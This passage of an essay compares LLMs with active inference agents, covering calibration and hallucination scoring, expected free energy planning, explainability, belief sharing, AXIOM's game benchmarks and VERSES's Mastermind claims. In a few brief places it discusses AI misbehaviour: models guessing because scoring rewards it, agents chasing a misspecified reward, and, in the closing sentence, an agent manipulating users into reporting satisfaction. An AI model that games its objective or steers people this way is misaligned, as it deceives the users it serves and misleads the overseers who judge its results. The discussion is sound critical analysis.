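If the LLM had stated 70% confidence, the penalty would have been 0.21. If it had stated 50% every time, the penalty would have been 0.25, so its overconfidence made its estimates no better than a coin toss. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but gives people little help in deciding when to take an umbrella.

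Active inference is mainly concerned with how beliefs about hidden causes guide action. For example, an electrician who is unsure whether a lamp or its socket is faulty tries the lamp in another socket to reduce that uncertainty. A system could report its confidence accurately and still never come up with such a test.

### Why language models guess

OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech have argued that LLMs guess partly because developers reward them for it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on their joint work, Vempala (2025) first argues that a pretrained model is bound to produce some falsehoods when it cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones. An obscure person's birthday, for example, follows no pattern that a model could learn, so a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one.

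Vempala argues that later training makes this worse because it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error, which destroys calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already given an example. On a multiple-choice exam, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before this training and much less closely afterwards.

The incentive follows from the scoring. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of success is better than an admission of ignorance. Vempala proposes to keep zero for "I don't know" and subtract points for errors. With a penalty of c points, a model that is right with probability p should answer only if

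p − c(1 − p) > 0, or equivalently p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%. The overconfident LLM from the earlier example would gain 60 points from its 100 answers if its confidence were accurate, but it would actually lose 20. It would have scored zero by abstaining. Such a test therefore rewards a model for accurately estimating when it is likely to be wrong.

Some tests already record how often a model abstains. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

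Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate, but it measures how often a model fails to abstain, not how well calibrated it is. A model that guesses often could still be well calibrated if it attached low confidence to its guesses. The rate also ignores the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets five wrong and declines five, while another answers 40 correctly, gets six wrong and declines 54. The first model's rate is 50% and the second's is 10%, although the first gave fewer wrong answers. A model could reach 0% by declining every question.

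If Vempala is right about scoring, some of this guessing comes from how developers train their models, not from a fixed limit of the architecture, and developers could reduce it by changing what they reward. The rate does not measure how well a model chooses when to abstain.

### Uncertainty inside the network

An LLM may contain information about confidence that its answers do not express. It passes each token through a series of layers, each of which adds to the token's internal representation. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) treats these additions as a path and summarises its shape with eleven measures, including how large the steps are, how sharply they turn and how directly they approach the endpoint. The hypothesis is that the path's shape carries information about uncertainty. If so, a developer could extract a confidence estimate from an existing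 model without rebuilding it.

Reading out uncertainty would still not make the model act on it. In *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, Gamal Eldin (2026) argues that the uncertainty of current LLMs can describe their outputs but not regulate them. The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. Erasing a wrong token takes a computer as much energy as erasing a right one, so energy use does not depend on accuracy. Gamal Eldin also compared the spread of next-token probabilities with accuracy in Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on tasks requiring increasing amounts of causal reasoning.

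The argument from energy proves too much, because it applies equally to an active inference program on the same computer. Errors count against such a program because of its objective, and training gives an LLM an objective too. An agent that fails a task because it did not check a doubtful assumption can learn through reinforcement to check next time. TasteVal rewards this behaviour, since a researcher who ignored what was still uncertain would waste experiments. But a high score would not show whether the model represents that uncertainty explicitly, as Friston, Ramstead and their co-authors require.

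Developers can also build explicit uncertainty into a transformer. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) replaces the ordinary units in the feed-forward parts of the network with small units that compute with probability distributions, and leaves the rest of the design unchanged. The network still trained stably and predicted text well, and repeated sampling from it gave informative measures of uncertainty. A follow-up, *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026), adds a feedback loop that intervenes in the network's internal computation and makes more use of underused deeper layers. The first experiments used small models, so it is still unknown how much computation this approach would need at the scale of the leading LLMs.

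## How active inference agents plan, and whether they are safer

An active inference agent compares plans by what it would achieve and what it would learn from each. Ramstead and various co-authors expect such agents to be easier to explain than LLMs and easier to align with people. The three papers that argue this include no experiments.

### The planning loop

The agent repeats four steps:

1. It updates its beliefs about the world from the latest observation, by lowering variational free energy.
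2. It lists candidate plans, each a sequence of actions.
3. It predicts what it would observe under each plan and gives the plan a score, the expected free energy.
4. It takes the first action of the plan with the lowest score, then observes again.

The score is

G = −E[ln p(o|C)] − expected information gain

C is the set of preferences the designer wrote into the model, and p(o|C) is the probability they give to an outcome o. E is an average over the outcomes the agent predicts for the plan. The first term is high when a plan will probably lead to outcomes the designer marked as unlikely. The information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change once it sees the outcome, measured by the same KL divergence that appears in variational free energy. The formula subtracts this gain, so an informative plan gets a better score. Friston and colleagues describe the formula as a union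 of two older theories, one about designing the most informative experiment and one about making the best decision.

### A prize in one of two boxes

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The agent can open a box at once or first look at a cue that points to the right box 90% of the time. The designer's preferences assign a probability of 0.70 to finding the prize, 0.02 to opening the wrong box and 0.28 to having no result yet. The preferences don't favor any reading of the cue over another.

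If the agent guesses, it has an even chance of either outcome, so the first term is −(0.5 ln 0.70 + 0.5 ln 0.02), or 2.13. Opening a box also reveals where the prize is, an information gain of 0.69, which reduces G to 1.44. If the agent looks at the cue, it gets no result yet, so the first term is −ln 0.28, or 1.27. The cue provides an information gain of 0.37, which reduces G to 0.90. The agent looks at the cue because G is lower than for guessing.

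The agent is now 90% confident in one box. Opening that box scores 0.39. Looking again scores 1.13, because the agent would learn much less from a second reading than from the first and would still get no result. It opens the box because that option has the lower score.

With different preferences, the same agent behaves quite differently:

| Preferences for prize, wrong box, no result | G for guessing | G for looking | First action |
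|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.02, 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.90 | Look |
| 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.02 | Guess |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.93 | Guess |

The first agent's caution came from the designer's preferences, and shifting them by three percentage points was enough to remove it. Opening a box is more informative than looking first, so the information term favours guessing in every row. In the middle row, the agent guesses only because of this term. Without it, guessing would score 1.68 and looking 1.39, and the agent would look first. This is a problem for any claim that an agent is safer because it acts to reduce uncertainty, since the less cautious action can be the more informative one.

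### Preferences and rewards

A common worry about reinforcement learning is that an agent will pursue the reward its designer wrote down instead of the result the designer wanted. An active inference agent's preferences can also fail to match what its designer wanted. In the box example, the logarithms of these preferences act as rewards of −0.36 for the prize, −3.91 for the wrong box and −1.27 for no result.

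Friston and colleagues regard reward as a special case, in which an agent has a very precise preference for one outcome and very vague preferences about all others. An active inference agent can have preferences of different strengths about many outcomes. Their examples are a firm preference for not being eaten and a mild one for coffee over tea. On this view, the agent tries to satisfy many constraints at once rather than maximize a single number.

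That could make some failures less likely, since a designer can specify what the agent should avoid as well as what it should achieve. But the designer still has to think of what to avoid. If opening a box might break a vase and the model has no variable for the vase, that risk won't affect the scores. The agent is also uncertain only about where the prize is, not about whether it should want the prize.

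In practice the difference is often even smaller. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), a study of four kinds of preference in a simple grid world, notes that researchers who test active inference on reinforcement learning tasks commonly treat the task's reward as the preferred observation.

### Where the curiosity comes from

Friston and colleagues present curiosity as an "existential imperative" that follows from the same mathematics as perception. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute the derivation. Variational free energy penalises an agent for changing its beliefs. When Millidge and colleagues extended the formula to future observations, the penalty remained, so an agent that minimised the extended version would pursue its preferences while learning as little as possible.

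Getting from there to expected free energy requires subtracting the expected information gain. Millidge and his two colleagues conclude that the exploration term is present "by construction". They do not object to using it, and they propose another objective that also contains it. That objective is based on the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. All three later co-wrote the 2022 programme, which has twenty authors.

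*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) offers a reply by recovering the planning score from minimising an ordinary variational free energy, after adding preferences and "epistemic priors" to the generative model. Perception and planning then share one objective. However, someone still has to add the epistemic priors, so exploration remains a modelling choice.

Designers of reinforcement learning agents can make that choice too. Millidge and colleagues cite several who added a bonus for information gain, but consider active inference more elegant because its standard score already includes that term. A robot's behaviour depends on its score, not on how the score was derived, so these examples undercut the white paper's claim that seeking informative actions is what active inference adds to model-based reinforcement learning.

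### Systems that explain themselves

Albarracin and colleagues want an AI system to report why it acted. Their design has three levels. The lowest infers the state of the world and selects outward actions. The second treats those inferences as data and controls attention, or how much weight the system gives to different evidence. The third tracks where attention is directed. An LLM then translates these internal states into ordinary language.

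They did not build or test this system. As evidence that it is possible, they cite earlier work, including a 2019 model by Smith and colleagues that could report on its own emotional states.

The interface looks like the weak point, because most users would read only the LLM's account of the labelled variables, which could be wrong. An auditor who understands such models could inspect the variables directly. Ramstead and Fox worked on this design and later co-wrote the white paper, which treats people's verbal explanations of their own behaviour as unreliable. The labels can also mislead. A variable that a bank's engineers call "ability to repay" may mostly track an applicant's postcode once the model has learned from data.

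LLMs have become less opaque since 2023, when Albarracin and colleagues called neural networks black boxes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers extracted millions of features, or recurring patterns of activity, from the LLM Claude 3 Sonnet. Many matched concepts that people could recognise. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

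Researchers can therefore label some parts of an LLM after training, which narrows the advantage of a model whose parts are labeled from the start. Labels alone do not explain a decision, because it depends on the combination of many features. An active inference model with as many variables would have the same problem, but nobody has yet built one that large to compare.

### Shared beliefs and alignment

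The 2022 programme extends the design from one agent to many. Friston and colleagues want agents to send each other beliefs as probability distributions, so that every message shows how confident its sender is. They imagine a person locked in a dark room who feels a tail, then several legs, then a trunk, and concludes that the room contains an elephant. Friends spread around the same room could pool what each had felt and reach that conclusion sooner.

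To combine such messages, the agents must share parts of their generative models, so the programme calls for a shared modelling language and communication protocol. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) summarises the programme's roadmap as stages from today's AI through "sentient", "sophisticated" and "sympathetic" to "shared" intelligence. "Sentient" here means only that a system responds to what it senses. Friston and colleagues set out a vision for a decade of research and did not test whether such a network would be safer.

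Pooling beliefs can also spread mistakes. If five people say "elephant" because they all heard it from a sixth, their agreement adds no evidence, and a listener who treats the five reports as independent will be overconfident. Friston and colleagues expect belief sharing to limit eccentric beliefs, which can arise in the population but cannot become the norm. This would help against one faulty agent, but it could also lead the group to disregard the only agent that has noticed a problem.

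The most direct claim about alignment comes from the white paper, where Ramstead and colleagues say that a shared representational format is a prerequisite for it. They report no test of this claim. Even if they are right, a shared format would not guarantee alignment. Two chess players represent the board in the same way but want opposite results, and a fraudster benefits from understanding the victim. A shared format might help people notice that a machine has the wrong goal, which would be valuable, but it would not determine the machine's goal.

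### The cost of planning

An agent that chooses among four actions at each step and plans ten steps ahead has more than a million (4¹⁰) plans to score, and must average over the possible outcomes of each. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that probabilistic models bring "severe computational challenges" and rely on approximations. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* describes a way for engineers to trade accuracy against computation separately in each part of a model.

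Progress to larger problems has been slow. *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier active inference agents played versions of Pong on grids of 5 by 6 or 8 by 4 squares. In its benchmark, a bat has to catch a falling ball, positions vary continuously and the sensors can be noisy. The agent samples 100 to 400 plans at each step and looks up to 100 steps ahead, or less than two seconds of play. Most of the experiments leave out the information term.

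These shortcuts affect safety as well as speed. An agent that samples 100 plans picks the best of those 100, and the cautious plan may not be among them. The uncertainty an agent expresses also depends on its model. Kaul and colleagues found that an agent that strongly believed its sensors were free of noise could trust noisy readings too much.

### AXIOM against DreamerV3

The most detailed comparison with deep learning is *AXIOM* (2025), a paper from VERSES named after the agent it describes. AXIOM learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen, without a neural network. It has four linked models:

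- one groups pixels into objects;
- one sorts the objects into types;
- one describes their motion with a growing set of simple patterns, such as a ball in free flight;
- one learns how objects affect each other and which events bring reward.

AXIOM adds a component to a model when the existing ones fit an observation poorly, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant components. It is a working system whose design resembles the object-centred one in the white paper.

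Its developers compared it with two reinforcement learning agents: DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model and uses it to choose actions, and BBF, which learns to act without a world model. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps, with ten repetitions. The table gives the average total reward, where higher is better.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | DreamerV3 | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
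| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −114 | −90 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 14 | −1 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −27 | −48 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −45 | −37 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 35 | 101 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 60 | 86 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −21 | −26 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 6 | 4 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 168 | 122 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −55 | −96 |

AXIOM beat DreamerV3 in seven games, several by a wide margin, and tied in Jump. It had lower averages in Cross and Drive, although the paper describes its scores as "higher, or on par" in every game.

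The version without curiosity did better than the full agent in eight games, and better than both rivals in nine. The developers explain that the information term led AXIOM into informative states that lowered its score. This result is awkward for a proposal that treats curiosity as essential to intelligence. The short trials may partly explain it, since an agent with only 10,000 steps has little time to benefit from what it learns.

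AXIOM was also much smaller than DreamerV3, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters compared with 420 million. On one A100 graphics processor, AXIOM took 270 to 552 milliseconds per step to learn and plan, while DreamerV3 took about 1,044. At those speeds, a full run takes 45 to 92 minutes for AXIOM and nearly three hours for DreamerV3. BBF, which does no planning, would need about 23 minutes.

The games gave AXIOM an advantage. AXIOM's developers designed them, and they consist of single-coloured shapes that move and collide, as AXIOM's built-in assumptions describe. The developers name those hand-made assumptions as the main limitation and leave Atari and Minecraft to future work.

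The experiment partly supports the claim about explanation. The developers could plot where AXIOM predicted rewards and penalties, and in one game a cluster at the bottom of the screen marked the penalty for missing the ball. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they moved. The developers could see the cause, so they had it identify objects by shape alone, and its performance recovered. They did not test whether other people could use the model to predict or correct the agent's behaviour.

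Ramstead was publishing from Noumenal Labs by the time AXIOM appeared. The paper cites Beck and Ramstead's work on Markov blankets and acknowledges discussions with Beck, but does not credit Ramstead with any part in the project.

### The Mastermind comparison

VERSES has also compared its commercial product, Genius, with LLMs at Mastermind, a game in which the player has to find a hidden code of four coloured pegs. With six colours, there are 1,296 possible codes. After each guess, the player learns how many pegs are right in both colour and position, and how many in colour only.

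VERSES's *Genius Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*, from December 2024, reported that Genius solved all 100 games within ten guesses and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 71. Genius averaged 3.1 seconds per game on a laptop, and o1-preview averaged 345 seconds on the games it solved. VERSES put the total cost at roughly 5 cents for Genius and $263 for o1-preview. Two months later, VERSES's *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind* reported a 45% success rate for R1 and reused the earlier figures for Genius.

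Gabriel René, the chief executive of VERSES and a co-author of the 2022 and 2023 papers, said the first result exposed the limits of language-based models in logical reasoning. The result is weak evidence for that, because the game has fixed rules and a small set of possible codes. A short conventional program can play it by crossing off the codes that each answer rules out. In 1976 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a method that never needs more than five guesses, while Genius needed 5.6 on average.

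The company ran the tests itself, and both LLMs are now long out of date. VERSES's two accounts do not mention Ramstead.

### Combining the two approaches

Proposals for combining LLMs with active inference differ in what they would have each do. Albarracin and colleagues had already proposed using an LLM to put an active inference agent's beliefs into words. In 2025 VERSES suggested that Genius agents could act as orchestrators, calling on LLMs and other systems for the tasks each does best. *The Missing Reward*, from the same year, proposes using the LLM as the agent's world model. *Towards smart and adaptive agents for active sensing on edge devices* (2025) describes a similar division for deep learning more generally, in which a neural network handles perception and active inference selects the actions.

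If the LLM only reports, an error in its account need not affect what the agent does. If it supplies the world model, every plan depends on its predictions, so the objection to word models applies to the whole agent. People could inspect how the agent scores plans, but the predictions behind the scores would come from the LLM, which is the hardest part to inspect.

*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) applies expected free energy to conversation. The agent holds a probabilistic belief about the user's state and scores each possible next move by how uncertain it would still be after the user's reply, and by how well the predicted reply fits its preferences. Such an agent can ask a question before it gives advice, which comes close to Friston's picture of an AI that asks people questions on its own initiative. Curiosity about the user is also a more promising route to safety than curiosity about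 the physical world, because the agent is uncertain about the person it serves. But the designer still decides which replies the agent should prefer, and an agent that prefers satisfied users could learn to steer them towards saying they are satisfied.
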